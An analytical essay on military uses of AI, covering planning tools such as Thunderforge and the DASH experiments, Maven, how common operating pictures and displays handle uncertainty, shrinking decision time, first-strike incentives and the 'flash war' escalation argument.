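In May 2025 Bob Stephenson, an official at Indo-Pacific Command, said his headquarters would soon use Thunderforge in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise against a simulated enemy. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) quotes him as saying the command was already using an LLM to assess courses of action. beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, an excerpt from an IEEE Spectrum article, adds that the command tried some of the system's functions in a tabletop exercise that June.

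The design uses several AI agents, which are LLM programs that carry out parts of a task with some independence. Each acts as a digital staff officer, and together they criticise a plan from the viewpoints of different kinds of forces. The system is eventually meant to query internal databases and run the Pentagon's own simulations. Bryce Goodman, who leads the programme, acknowledges that an LLM might produce a convincing plan that, on closer inspection, sends a warship through Australia.

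These accounts show what the Pentagon wants from Thunderforge and that a major headquarters has tried it, but they are not evidence that it plans well. None of them reports how many plans it produced, how many were sound, or how they compared with the staff's own.

### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force ran three experiments in 2025 called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Software teams had about two weeks to build or adapt a tool for a particular task, and the Air Force then compared each tool's output with the work of human crews. After the first experiment, the Air Force claimed that AI had made planning seven times faster, with no more mistakes than people made.

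In DASH 2, held in July, the task was to match weapons to targets. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes Major General Robert Claude as saying that human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. The AI tools were therefore about 400 times faster per plan. But Claude said that not all the AI plans would have worked. The errors were subtle, such as not choosing the right sensor for the weather, and a reviewer needs more expertise to spot these than to spot absurd mistakes.

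The official account is more favourable. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) says the software was as accurate as humans. Both accounts can be true if the human plans had faults too. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. The department says that 70 per cent of one algorithm's solutions were valid, and that a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, 300 solutions would include 90 invalid ones, and a crew would have to find them or trust the software's ranking to put them near the bottom.

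The claim that AI had outperformed human planners came from DASH 3, held in September. Crews from the United States, Canada and Britain worked with tools from six companies and one Air Force team. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that the AI made recommendations up to 90 per cent faster than traditional methods, and that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took around 19 minutes, and only 48 per cent of their options met that standard. The organisers saw no hallucinations.

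A success rate of 48 per cent seems very low for professionals, but the conditions explain much of it. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately taken the crews outside their normal training (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, 2026). Most knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, electronic warfare and other unfamiliar subjects. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training. The crews had an hour to work with about 20 pages of new documents and unclassified stand-ins for their usual data. Under pressure, they forgot or misremembered what they had read.

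The problems were new to the tools as well, but the developers of the best one had standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use. The 97 per cent is therefore the score of one carefully prepared tool, and neither account gives the scores of the others. The Air Force did the evaluation itself and did not publish the number of plans behind the percentages or the rules for calling a plan viable. A fairer test would give an experienced crew familiar problems and the same cleaned-up data.

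According to Ohlund, none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out. The simulation left out most weather, so people announced effects such as a closed airfield manually. This omission matters because the example error Claude gave from DASH 2 involved weather.

The published results of all three sprints cover speed, quantity and validity, but not how an opponent would interpret a plan. That omission may be reasonable for an airstrike in the middle of a war. But one of the DASH 3 problems was to protect a disabled, drifting Navy ship, and in peacetime that kind of incident can start a crisis. A plan to surround the ship with fighters could be tactically valid and still lead the other side to expect an attack.

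### The Pentagon's 2026 strategy

In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the US Department of Defense now calls itself, issued an AI strategy memo that makes both simulation and planning priorities. One of its seven lead projects, Ender's Foundry, is meant to accelerate AI-enabled simulation, along with feedback loops that link simulation to development and operations, though the memo doesn't explain how those loops would work. Another, Agent Network, is meant to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. The department asked for first demonstrations of both projects within six months.

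Under the strategy, the department accepts some risk in exchange for speed, on the grounds that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Project leaders must report how quickly they deploy systems and complete operational cycles. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review.

The memo also requires that the latest commercial models reach users within 30 days of public release. Changing the model inside a planning tool can change the tool's behaviour, as happened with Snow Globe's personas, so a month may leave little time to check whether an update ranks riskier plans higher. The unclassified text contains no measure of escalation for simulations or plans, and uses the word "escalate" only for passing bureaucratic disputes to a senior official. Classified annexes may say more, and other Pentagon rules still apply. Even so, officials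 must report cycle times every month, which gives them a stronger reason to improve speed than to reduce escalation risk, which the unclassified text does not require them to measure.

### Chinese AI commanders and simulated planning

Researchers at the Joint Operations College of China's National Defence University have built an AI commander for virtual wars. Chen, in *Chinese scientists create and cage world’s first AI commander*, reports that they modelled it on human military leaders, including their personalities and weaknesses. EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World’s 1st Virtual Military Commander* adds that the AI has supreme command in large computer wargames at the college. But China forbids AI to lead its armed forces, and the researchers confined the program to a laboratory.

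Other projects are closer to staff work. Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research has highlighted War Skull, a wargaming system used by China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). Defense One (2025) reports that the second generation, launched in 2020, combines modular strategies to adapt to different opponents, though its value in real combat is uncertain. A laboratory at the People's Armed Police Engineering University has developed a system that adds LLMs to command software for task planning. A team at the PLA's Information Engineering University connected a military AI to commercial LLMs for tasks that included combat simulation. The team's 2023 paper says the results can assist human decisions, according to South China Morning Post's *China’s military lab AI connects to commercial large language models*.

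These reports are good evidence that Chinese institutions are researching simulated planning. They don't show that a Chinese headquarters relies on such a tool, and none includes a trial with figures like those from DASH. According to War on the Rocks, Chinese military writing generally reserves final authority for a human commander. One 2025 article argues that only a person can bear the risk and responsibility of war.

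A human commander still needs enough experience to question a plan. In January 2026, China's defence ministry announced that Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli were under investigation. War on the Rocks describes them as the last two top Chinese military leaders with substantial operational experience. Their removal might leave leaders more dependent on simulated experience, but there is no public evidence that it has.

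In *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, Nouwens warns that if the PLA adopts AI-enabled command, foreign governments may not understand how it reaches decisions or which data it uses. She expects this to increase the risk of escalation.

### When simulated success makes a war look winnable

A favourable result can mislead planners even if they have months to study it. Suppose Blue simulates the capture of the island and succeeds in 90 per cent of runs. The program stops when the island falls, so the figure covers only the battle. Blue's leaders may still take it as a forecast for the whole war, including whether Red will accept the loss, attack somewhere else or bring in an ally. More runs won't reveal these responses if the simulated Red has no way to make them.

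Choosing the best performer from many simulated plans can also make a mediocre plan look strong. Suppose the software drafts a hundred plans, each with a real success rate of 50 per cent, and simulates each one ten times. The chance that a given plan succeeds in nine or ten of its runs is 11/1,024, or about 1 per cent. But the chance that at least one of the hundred does so is 1 − (1 − 11/1,024)¹⁰⁰, or about 66 per cent. The plan at the top of the commander's list would then show a success rate of at least 90 per cent, although its real rate is still 50 per cent.

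Running the winning plan another thousand times would expose that luck, but it wouldn't correct an error that all the runs share. If the simulated Red calls up its reserves more slowly than the real Red would, plans that depend on slow reserves will rank highest, and planners could mistake a flaw in the software for a weakness in Red.

Some marketing encourages this kind of confidence. Scale AI, the lead company on Thunderforge, wrote that fully developed systems would run millions of physics-based simulations and help commanders understand the best solutions "before the enemy has had their say". Physics is much less useful for predicting whether a government will give in after a missile strike than for predicting the missile's flight.

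People can also take false lessons from a simulated war and carry them into later decisions. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Wargaming Needs AI. The Department of War Isn’t Ready* notes that researchers call this "negative learning". The group, which supports more use of AI in wargames, says the department doesn't require standard reports of its wargames' results or systematically study what the games change. If so, the department would struggle to tell whether simulated victories were making its planners bolder.

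Official Chinese military thought includes the idea that a state can control a war. PLA writers use the term "war situation control" for steering the course and intensity of a conflict. *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* (Bresnick, 2024) describes Chinese strategists as apparently optimistic that planning and technology can control a conventional local war, although they have grown more cautious and are less confident about nuclear escalation. PLA guidance from 2013 held that measured escalation could even help achieve political goals. A planner who already believes that escalation can be controlled could take a good simulated result as confirmation that the next step is safe. Blue's software would encourage the same mistake if it gave the second battery a high score and no escalation penalty.

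Many Chinese defence scholars doubt that AI will make war easier to control. Bresnick reviewed more than 50 Chinese academic articles on AI and future warfare, mostly by people with links to the PLA or the defence industry. Almost all those that discussed escalation argued that AI would make dangerous spirals harder to stop. Experts at the National University of Defense Technology expect large-scale military use of AI to make the outbreak and escalation of crises more uncertain. Others worry that states will rush systems into service without proper testing, or that unexplained AI behaviour will undermine the control of nuclear weapons.

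These scholars disagree with established Chinese crisis theory, which makes their doubts more telling than the same warnings from a foreign rival. Bresnick cautions that the articles aren't official guidance, and he saw no sign that Beijing would soon change its approach. The scholars worry mainly about the pace of operations, machines that make decisions and systems that behave unpredictably. Their articles support the view that a war fought with AI may be hard to control, but they don't establish that simulated success makes planners overconfident.

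That claim still rests mostly on reasoning. Neither the COA-GPT study nor the published DASH results report whether people became more willing to start or widen a fight after seeing a high score. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of officers the same plan, showing only one group a favourable simulation, and asking both how likely they think the war is to stay limited.

Simulation can also counter overconfidence by exposing a bad plan before anyone tries it. A program that checks routes against a map would catch Goodman's warship immediately. Thunderforge's agents are supposed to look for weaknesses that human planners have missed, and even COA-GPT's simple simulation showed that its plans lost more friendly units than those produced by other methods. Leaders also become overconfident without computers. If a minister believes that the island will fall in a day, a simulation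 that shows three weeks of heavy losses may be the best argument for restraint.

A failure in simulation can be more informative than a success. A plan that collapses against an enemy that only sits at the bridges and shoots will probably do no better against a thinking enemy, while a win over the simpler enemy is weak evidence that the plan is sound. Failure is less informative when the simulation makes Red too strong, which could lead Blue to abandon a sound plan or to strike early out of fear.

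How much protection this gives depends on what the staff do with the failures. They could ask for the ten worst runs of the leading plan, let a human Red team choose its own replies, and keep the simulation going for a month after the island falls. A staff that has already decided to attack could instead use the same software to discard failed plans until one passes, and show the commander only that plan and its high score.

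## How an immersive command centre builds and shows its picture

Software that simulates a plan takes its starting positions from the common operating picture. If Blue's picture shows a rescue drone as a Red attack aircraft, every simulated battle starts with an attack aircraft that isn't there. A sensor report passes through several programs before anyone in the command room sees it, and some of the information about how uncertain it is can be lost at almost every stage.

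### From radar echo to red symbol

At 11.02 one of Blue's radars detects something low over the river. Radars constantly receive faint reflections from waves, birds and rain, so the software reports only echoes above a set strength. Raising this threshold keeps more birds off the screen but also misses more small drones. This echo is above the threshold, so the radar reports a position accurate to about 200 metres and a speed of 30 metres a second.

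Forty seconds later, a camera on a Blue drone films a small aircraft 1,200 metres further along. At 30 metres per second, the radar contact should have covered that distance, so the software joins the two reports into a track, a running record of one object's movements. This is called sensor fusion. If two aircraft are flying close together, the software may add the film to the wrong aircraft's track.

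Headquarters want to fuse data from several sources because a single sensor seldom shows enough. AFCEA (2026), an association for military communications specialists, quotes Colonel Arnel David of NATO's military headquarters as saying that AI applied to only one system doesn't give "a whole picture". Fusion can also catch bad data, and NATO's Allied Command Transformation is developing a fusion engine, MEDUSA, to identify degraded or faked inputs.

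The software next estimates what the object is. Suppose its image-recognition program reports a weapon under the aircraft, and that it makes this report for 70 per cent of armed drones but also for 30 per cent of harmless aircraft. If half of the recent contacts over the river were armed Red drones, the chance that this is another one is (0.5 × 0.7) ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3), or 70 per cent. If only one in ten were, the chance would be about 21 per cent with the same report. The confidence value therefore depends heavily on the assumed share of armed drones, which someone may have entered weeks before the crisis.

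An armed drone is also not necessarily hostile. *Transparency of Military Threat Evaluation through Visualizing Uncertainty and System Rationale* (Helldin, Falkman and colleagues, 2013) describes threat evaluation as determining a target's intent, capability and opportunity. The film is evidence of the drone's capability and the track is evidence of its opportunity, but neither shows whether its operator has orders to fire. Blue's software still records the drone as "70 per cent hostile".

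The figure can also rise without any new evidence. If the drone unit sends its footage to brigade headquarters, and the brigade then files its own report of an armed aircraft, the software may count that report as a second, independent sighting. The odds would rise from 7:3 to 49:9, or about 84 per cent, although both reports come from the same camera.

Much of the remaining doubt is lost when the software places the track on the map. Military symbols show only a small number of identities. The 2008 edition of *MIL-STD-2525*, the US Department of Defense's standard for these symbols, uses red for both suspect and hostile tracks. If Blue's software labels a track suspect above 60 per cent and hostile above 90, this aircraft, at 70 per cent, appears in the same red as one at 99. A label or a different outline can still distinguish the two, but someone at the back of the room will mostly see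 the colour. A simple symbol also doesn't show the 200-metre error in the position the radar reports. It may look the same three minutes after the last report, when the aircraft could be more than five kilometres away.

One red symbol that is probably right may do little harm, but several together can overstate the threat. If a commander's display marks ten tracks as hostile, and each is 70 per cent likely to be so, then on average three of them are not hostile. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are hostile is 0.7¹⁰, or just under 3 per cent.

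Blue's software sounds an alert when any red track comes within ten kilometres of the air-defence battery, whether the track is 70 or 99 per cent likely to be hostile. It then suggests that the battery shoot, and displays a 90 per cent chance of a hit. For a track that is 70 per cent likely to be hostile, the chance of shooting down a hostile aircraft is 0.7 × 0.9, or 63 per cent, and the chance of shooting down a harmless one is 0.3 × 0.9, or 27 per cent. The screen shows neither figure. Blue could therefore attack a Red rescue drone looking for survivors from the missing patrol boat because the displayed odds looked good.

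Some simplification is unavoidable, because a headquarters may follow hundreds of tracks and nobody can act on hundreds of percentages. In air defence, operators may have only a few minutes to identify an object, and *Effects of visualizing uncertainty on decision-making in a target identification scenario* (2014) notes that late decisions, like wrong ones, can have severe consequences. But even if the map has to stay simple, the software could keep the 70 per cent in the track's record and use it in the alert and the suggested response.

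### Walls, terrain tables, headsets and digital twins

The oldest kind of immersive display is a very large screen. In 2000 the Institute for Creative Technologies, a research centre at the University of Southern California that works for the US Army, built a training exercise around a curved screen more than nine metres wide. A trainee stood in front of it and had to decide whether a convoy in Bosnia should stop to help an injured child. Hill (2025) recalls in *25 Years of Wargaming at ICT* that the sound system could make a helicopter seem to pass through the ceiling.

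A terrain table, an electronic version of the sand table, shows the ground as a three-dimensional model that staff can stand around. Headsets can show the same kind of model without a table. A virtual-reality headset replaces the wearer's surroundings, while an augmented-reality headset adds symbols or models to the real room. Officers in different places can meet around the same map in a shared virtual room, so a headquarters can spread out and become harder to destroy with one missile.

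A three-dimensional map helps when height matters. A planner can see at once that a ridge blocks Red's radar, which takes some skill to work out from contour lines. But hills can hide units from the planner, and distances are harder to compare when the map is viewed at an angle.

A digital twin is a computer model of a real area or force, updated with incoming data. Staff can use it to see a river as it is now and then simulate the next six hours from that point. This would save them from entering every position by hand.

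The Institute for Creative Technologies was still developing headset interfaces for a shared common operating picture in February 2025. Hill says they should serve everyone from division commanders to individual soldiers, and adapt the picture to each user's role, mission and security level. That would reduce clutter, but people who think they are looking at the same picture may not be. For example, the commander's headset could show the aircraft as a rescue drone, based on a classified source, while the battery crew, who lack the clearance, still see it in red.

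### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System is a very widely used command-and-control platform built by the American software company Palantir. It grew out of a Pentagon project that began in 2017 by applying machine learning to drone footage. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026) describes what Palantir has shown publicly. The platform takes in data from more than 150 sources, including satellite images, radar and intercepted signals, and algorithms trained on millions of labelled images pick out objects. Yellow boxes mark potential targets, and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. A tool called the AI Asset Tasking Recommender then proposes a weapon for each target.

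Maven therefore covers nearly the whole path of Blue's radar contact, from detection to suggested response. A yellow box can mark a strong match or a marginal one, and the viewer can't tell which unless the screen also shows how confident the algorithm is. According to the Reuters story *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (Newsmax, 2026), Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people select and approve the targets. How much protection this gives depends partly on whether those people can see how uncertain a match is.

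In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a "program of record", with stable long-term funding, by the end of September. A Pentagon official said that month that the number of users had grown from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Tom's Hardware had reported just over 20,000 active users in the spring, so the counts probably use different definitions. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. Officials now also use it for logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026), an article named after the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. The Coast Guard wants Maven too, according to *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan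 includes Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

Stanley says Maven helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. That is about one target every four minutes. The number is good evidence that the system works at scale, but it doesn't measure how many targets the system identified correctly. Tom's Hardware also reports that about 20 people at the 18th Airborne Corps have matched the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell during the Iraq war. If so, the process now involves far fewer people who might notice a mistake.

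NATO bought its own version in March 2025, only six months after outlining what it needed, DefenseScoop reported. The system reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026, according to *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, 2026). NATO has cleared it for use on its classified network, including in real missions. An image from a NATO video, reproduced in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026), shows a map interface. So this widely used system can present its picture on an ordinary flat map, without a headset or a three-dimensional model.

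The same software also runs exercises. During Steadfast Deterrence 2026, the Joint Warfare Centre tested Maven's ability to automate parts of the script and the opposing force's responses. This lets staff practise on the system they would use in a war and learn how far to trust it. In an exercise, the organisers know what every symbol represents. If the red symbols are always correct, officers may come to expect the same in a real crisis. Organisers could avoid this by deliberately giving a few symbols the wrong identity.

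### Quantico and a demonstration in Brussels

The US Marine Corps dedicated the General Robert B. Neller Center, a wargaming building at Quantico, Virginia, in May 2024. It has more than 100,000 square feet and can run several games at once at different levels of secrecy. *Marine Corps Dedicates the General Robert B. Neller Center* (Close, 2024) reports a staff of 183 and a goal of having five teams each run four wargames a year. The largest games could have 250 participants.

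At the centre's opening ceremony, the Marine Corps described plans for displays that show more of the battlefield across time and distance, and for analysis by people and computers while a game is still running. Immediate feedback is supposed to help players decide faster. The Marine Corps (2023) expected the centre to reach its first usable stage during 2025, but Shephard Media's *New rules* later put this in the 2026 fiscal year. The centre is for wargames and analysis, not for commanding live operations.

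In mid-2026 Lockheed Martin gave a sales demonstration of a virtual wargame in a conference room opposite NATO headquarters in Brussels, using a simulation platform called ACES. Unreal Engine, which many video games use, rendered military units moving across a chain of Pacific islands. In the first run, the defenders fired ATACMS missiles at an invasion fleet and failed to stop the landing. In the second, they had the newer, longer-range Precision Strike Missile and better sensors, and defeated the fleet before it reached the beach.

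Lockheed Martin makes both missiles. The second run also changed the missiles and the sensors together, so it couldn't show which made the difference. *As Warfare Evolves Virtual Wargaming Opens Up New Avenues For Militaries* (Neubert, 2026) quotes a company vice-president as saying that such tools could "absolutely" replace some field training. Two scripted runs before an audience of potential customers don't test the accuracy of ACES, though it may well be a useful simulation, and military leaders can use it to run many variations of a battle.

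### Experiments on headsets and maps

Civilian studies give some idea of when these displays help. *Use of Augmented Reality in Human Wayfinding* (2023) reviews wayfinding experiments. In an indoor study, a three-dimensional map caused less mental load than a flat one. In an outdoor study, an augmented-reality system caused more mental load than spoken directions or an ordinary mobile map. In another experiment, people using headsets or handheld augmented reality had an easier time than those with paper maps, but learned less about the layout of the area. A commander who depends on a headset could likewise know too little about the terrain when jamming cuts off the data.

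A search-and-rescue study tested augmented reality with drone teams, who had to pass locations between a remote operator and a colleague on site. *Leveraging Augmented Reality for Improved Situational Awareness During UAV-Driven Search and Rescue* (2024) reports that when the teams used augmented reality instead of radio, average mental demand fell from 63 to 46 on a standard workload scale and frustration fell from 60 to 24. Yet participants felt that they had performed better by radio. The study compared augmented reality with voice messages, and a flat map might have produced much of the same benefit.

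*Exploring the Design Space of Optical See-through AR Head-Mounted Displays* (2024) reports what at least 19 first responders thought of maps in a headset. They found both flat and three-dimensional maps useful, but some thought three-dimensional maps were better suited to training and planning than to emergencies, because they contain more detail and the user has to rotate them. These are opinions, not measurements of speed or accuracy, but they suggest that Blue's staff might study the river in three dimensions before a crisis and switch to a flat map when the alert sounds.

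How a display shows uncertainty may matter at least as much as whether it is flat. *Visualizing Uncertainty* (Kirschenbaum, Trafton and colleagues, 2014) cites a 2002 experiment by Finger and Bisantz in which blended or degraded icons improved performance in a radar identification task. A review by DST Group, Australia's defence research organisation, found that static marks for uncertainty generally supported decisions better than animated ones. In one target identification task, people did worse with a mark and a written confidence level than with the mark alone. The reviewers suspect that the extra information overloaded them.

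Printing "70%" beside every aircraft might therefore make Blue's picture harder to use. A faded or blended red symbol could work better, with the number available on request. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* describes one such design, a dot that shows more information when the pointer hovers over it. *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, by Gardony, Whitig and Okano, considers a headset display that gives a yes-or-no threat assessment with an estimate of the algorithm's uncertainty. However the probability is shown, an officer who knows that the aircraft is 70 per cent likely to be hostile still has to decide whether that is enough to shoot.

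In the Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual-reality simulation, Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt put participants in the position of an American president who learns of an incoming nuclear strike and has about 15 minutes to respond. They studied Princeton students and Washington policy professionals in late 2021, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security (SGS). In a Guardian report that appears in ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'*, Kütt said that most participants chose an escalatory option and very few decided not to respond.

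Richard Burt, a former American arms-control negotiator, said people who used the headset "come out a changed person". But the scenario also included an incoming attack, a short deadline and a set of retaliatory options, any of which could explain the choices people made. The researchers describe no comparison group that faced the same crisis on a flat screen, so their results don't show whether immersion affects escalation. The display experiments above didn't measure escalation. Immersion could plausibly raise or lower the risk of escalation, since a vivid crisis might frighten a leader into striking or make them more aware of what a strike would do.

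### What a shared picture can prevent

A shared picture is most useful when one unit lacks information that another has. Suppose Blue's coastguard sends a helicopter to search for the missing boat, and the battery's crew see only an unidentified contact on their own radar. If the coastguard's report reaches the common operating picture, the helicopter appears as friendly and the crew hold their fire. No-strike zones marked on the picture can protect a hospital in the same way. Replacing several systems with one also makes it less likely that someone will copy a position wrongly from one screen to another.

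These benefits are plausible, and they directly address accidental escalation. But the public figures for Maven are counts of users and targets, so they don't show how many mistaken attacks a better picture prevented. A useful trial would compare how often crews tried to engage friendly or civilian aircraft with and without the shared picture.

A shared picture also spreads mistakes, because the same red symbol reaches the battery, the brigade and the defence ministry at about the same time. If the battery and the brigade had separate maps, they might disagree about the aircraft, telephone each other and discover that neither is sure. A minister who hears the brigade describe a hostile aircraft and then sees it on the wall may think that two sources agree, when both depend on one piece of film. Automation bias could make the minister even less likely to question the report.

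Realistic graphics can make this worse by adding details that no sensor reported. The camera may have recorded only a dark patch, but the software needs a shape to draw the aircraft in three dimensions, so it might use a model of an attack drone from its library, with missiles under the wings. A detailed model over a realistic river looks much more like something a person has seen than a red diamond on a flat map, which is obviously a symbol. The designer could use a plain grey shape until the staff confirm the type, although this would look less impressive in a demonstration.

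Red's headquarters has its own picture, and its software must assign a symbol to Blue's launcher. If that symbol is hostile, Red's commanders may see a threatening launcher while Blue's see a threatening aircraft. Sharing more data within each headquarters won't resolve this, because neither side's sensors can detect the other's intentions.

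## Does AI shorten the time to decide?

Leaders in the river crisis need time to ask, wait and watch before they can learn each other's intentions. AI could give them more of that time by speeding up the staff who prepare a decision, but in the same crisis it could also leave them less by speeding up the attack that forces one.

### Counting the minutes

Decision time is the time people have left to deliberate before they must act, once their staff have detected and assessed a threat and written up the options. It equals *W* − (*a* + *o* + *t*), where *W* is the window from detection to the moment when someone must act, and *a*, *o* and *t* are the minutes the staff spend on assessment, on writing options, and on sending reports and orders.

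Here is an example with invented numbers. Blue learns that Red's rocket launchers are preparing to fire on the battery by the river, and expects the first salvo in 30 minutes. The staff need 8 minutes to assess the reports, 7 to write options, and 3 to send everything to the defence minister and relay her orders. These steps take 18 minutes, so she has 12 to think. If AI cuts the 18 minutes to 6, she has 24. But if Red also adopts AI and can fire after 15 minutes, she has 9, which is less than she had before either side used AI.

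| Minister's decision time | Red without AI (30-minute window) | Red with AI (15-minute window) |
|---|---|---|
| Blue without AI (18 minutes of staff work) | 12 minutes | None: the options arrive 3 minutes late |
| Blue with AI (6 minutes of staff work) | 24 minutes | 9 minutes |

Blue gains time by adopting AI whether or not Red does. If Red's leaders face the same numbers, they will adopt it too, and both governments will end up with 9 minutes instead of 12. If Red's AI had cut the window only to 20 minutes, however, the minister would have 14 minutes, 2 more than before. AI lengthens deliberation if it saves more staff time than the opponent's AI takes off the window.

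*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* describes this competition in speed as a security dilemma, in which one state's attempt to make itself safer makes others less safe. It quotes Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, who asked how America would respond if a rival's fully automated weapons could make decisions faster than people working with machines, "even if they're bad".

The minister may not get all the time the software saves. Plans produced in the US Air Force's DASH trials had errors that took expertise to spot. If Blue's staff need 4 minutes to check the AI's work, she gets 5 of the 9 minutes saved. If she distrusts the software and has the staff repeat everything by hand, she gets none. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, calls this kind of underuse a trust gap, in which people trust a technology less than its performance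 deserves. A headquarters could also use the saved time to attack sooner, a possibility the published DASH results don't cover.

When the window closes is partly a political choice. If Blue can lose the battery and still defend the river, the minister can wait to see whether the salvo comes before deciding. The same is true of nuclear weapons. Leaders who trust their second-strike capability, meaning that enough of their nuclear forces would survive an attack to retaliate, don't have to launch before the incoming missiles land.

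For leaders who do feel they must decide before impact, *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) puts the traditional window at roughly 15 to 30 minutes and says hypersonic weapons cut it to under 10. The hypersonic gliders it describes are not much faster than ordinary intercontinental missiles, but they manoeuvre around sensors, so the defender detects them later. The commentary attributes this ability to AI-enabled guidance, but gives no calculation for the shorter figure. A glider steered by conventional software would shorten the window just as much if it flew the same path.

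What leaders can do with the time also matters. AI Frontiers describes a tendency for leaders to settle on the first ideas raised. In the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, many of the most dangerous options that American officials considered came up in the early days and were later dropped. One panellist at a roundtable described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) said that "decision latency", or slowness in responding, can itself calm a crisis, as when diplomats take time to exchange messages. In 9 minutes, Blue's minister can choose from a list of options, but she probably can't send a proposal to Red's capital and get a considered answer. Even 24 minutes, the most that AI gives her, might not be enough.

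### The pull towards striking first

A short deadline is more dangerous when a leader thinks that waiting could be disastrous. Suppose Blue's minister believes that Red will attack with probability p. If she waits and Red attacks, Blue's loss is A. If she waits and no attack comes, the loss is zero. If she strikes first and starts the war herself, the loss is B. Waiting therefore has an expected loss of p × A, and striking first looks better when p × A is greater than B, which is the same as p being greater than B/A.

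With A at 100 and B at 60, the threshold is 0.6. If A rises to 150, the threshold falls to 0.4. A minister who puts the probability of attack at 0.5 would wait in the first case and strike in the second, even though Red's behaviour has not changed.

AI could raise A by making a force depend on something an enemy can destroy. If Blue's battery, drones and headquarters all rely on one data network, losing that network in the first minute would weaken Blue far more than losing a single radar. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, applies the capability/vulnerability paradox to this problem. When a military depends on a resource that its opponent could exploit or dominate, the opponent has a reason to strike first to disable the resource, and the military that depends on it has a reason to strike first while its forces still work.

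AI surveillance could have a similar effect on nuclear forces. A state that hides its missiles on trucks or submarines might fear that an enemy's drones and sensors will find them all. Horowitz doubts this would be easy. An attacker would have to track many trucks at once, send their positions to its weapons and hit them before they moved. Hunting submarines would take a huge number of sensors and better batteries. But a government that merely believes its missiles are exposed will also put A higher.

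The other two numbers, B and p, can also change. A simulation that makes a quick victory look likely could lower the minister's estimate of B. If B falls from 60 to 45 while A stays at 100, the threshold drops to 0.45. A display that counts one drone video as two sightings could raise p. Better software could also correct either error and make her more cautious.

This simple model leaves out many things, including protests, phone calls and the option to move the battery out of range. It treats p as fixed, although Red's decision depends partly on whether Red expects Blue to strike, so one side's preparations can raise p for the other. Nobody knows A or B precisely, and a single figure for the losses in a war doesn't show who would bear them.

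The model also assumes that the minister must choose now, when often the best option is to find out more. Suppose p is 0.5, A is 150 and B is 60, and a second sensor could establish in 10 minutes whether Red is really about to fire. The loss from striking now is 60, and the average loss from waiting without the sensor is 75. If she waits for the sensor and strikes only if it confirms the attack, the average loss is 0.5 × 60, or 30, assuming that a later strike would work just as well. She can do this if she has 12 minutes to decide, but with only 9 she must choose between the first two options, and striking now has the smaller loss. No real sensor is perfect, but the example shows how having three fewer minutes could lead a cautious minister to attack.

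### The flash war and the 2010 stock-market crash

The minister's time to decide is useful only if the forces at the river wait for her decision. Suppose Red's software switches its radar from searching to aiming when a Blue drone comes within five kilometres. Blue's software classes an aiming radar as a threat and jams it. Red's software treats jamming as the start of an attack and fires at the jammer, and Blue's battery fires back. If each response takes two seconds, the exchange takes eight seconds, and the duty officer is still reading the first alert. Nothing has malfunctioned, and each response might look reasonable on its own.

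This is the "flash war" argument. *Preventing a flash war*, a Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law paper by two military veterans and a mathematician, argues that software built to win battles could start a much larger conflict this way. They think human approval may only delay the process. A commander with minutes to respond is likely to rely on the machine's recommendation, and one side's restraint doesn't switch off the other side's machines. RAND explored a related danger in a wargame with human players and automated forces, but no known war has started this way.

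The argument takes its name from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. That afternoon, an automated program rapidly sold a large number of E-mini contracts, which let investors bet on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. According to Drum (2010), the sale was worth about $4 billion and came from a single firm that was trying to protect its investments. Prices plunged within minutes. Drum quotes CFTC and SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010), a report by the staff of two US financial regulators, which found that some of the pressure to sell eased during a five-second pause in E-mini trading and that prices stabilised when trading resumed.

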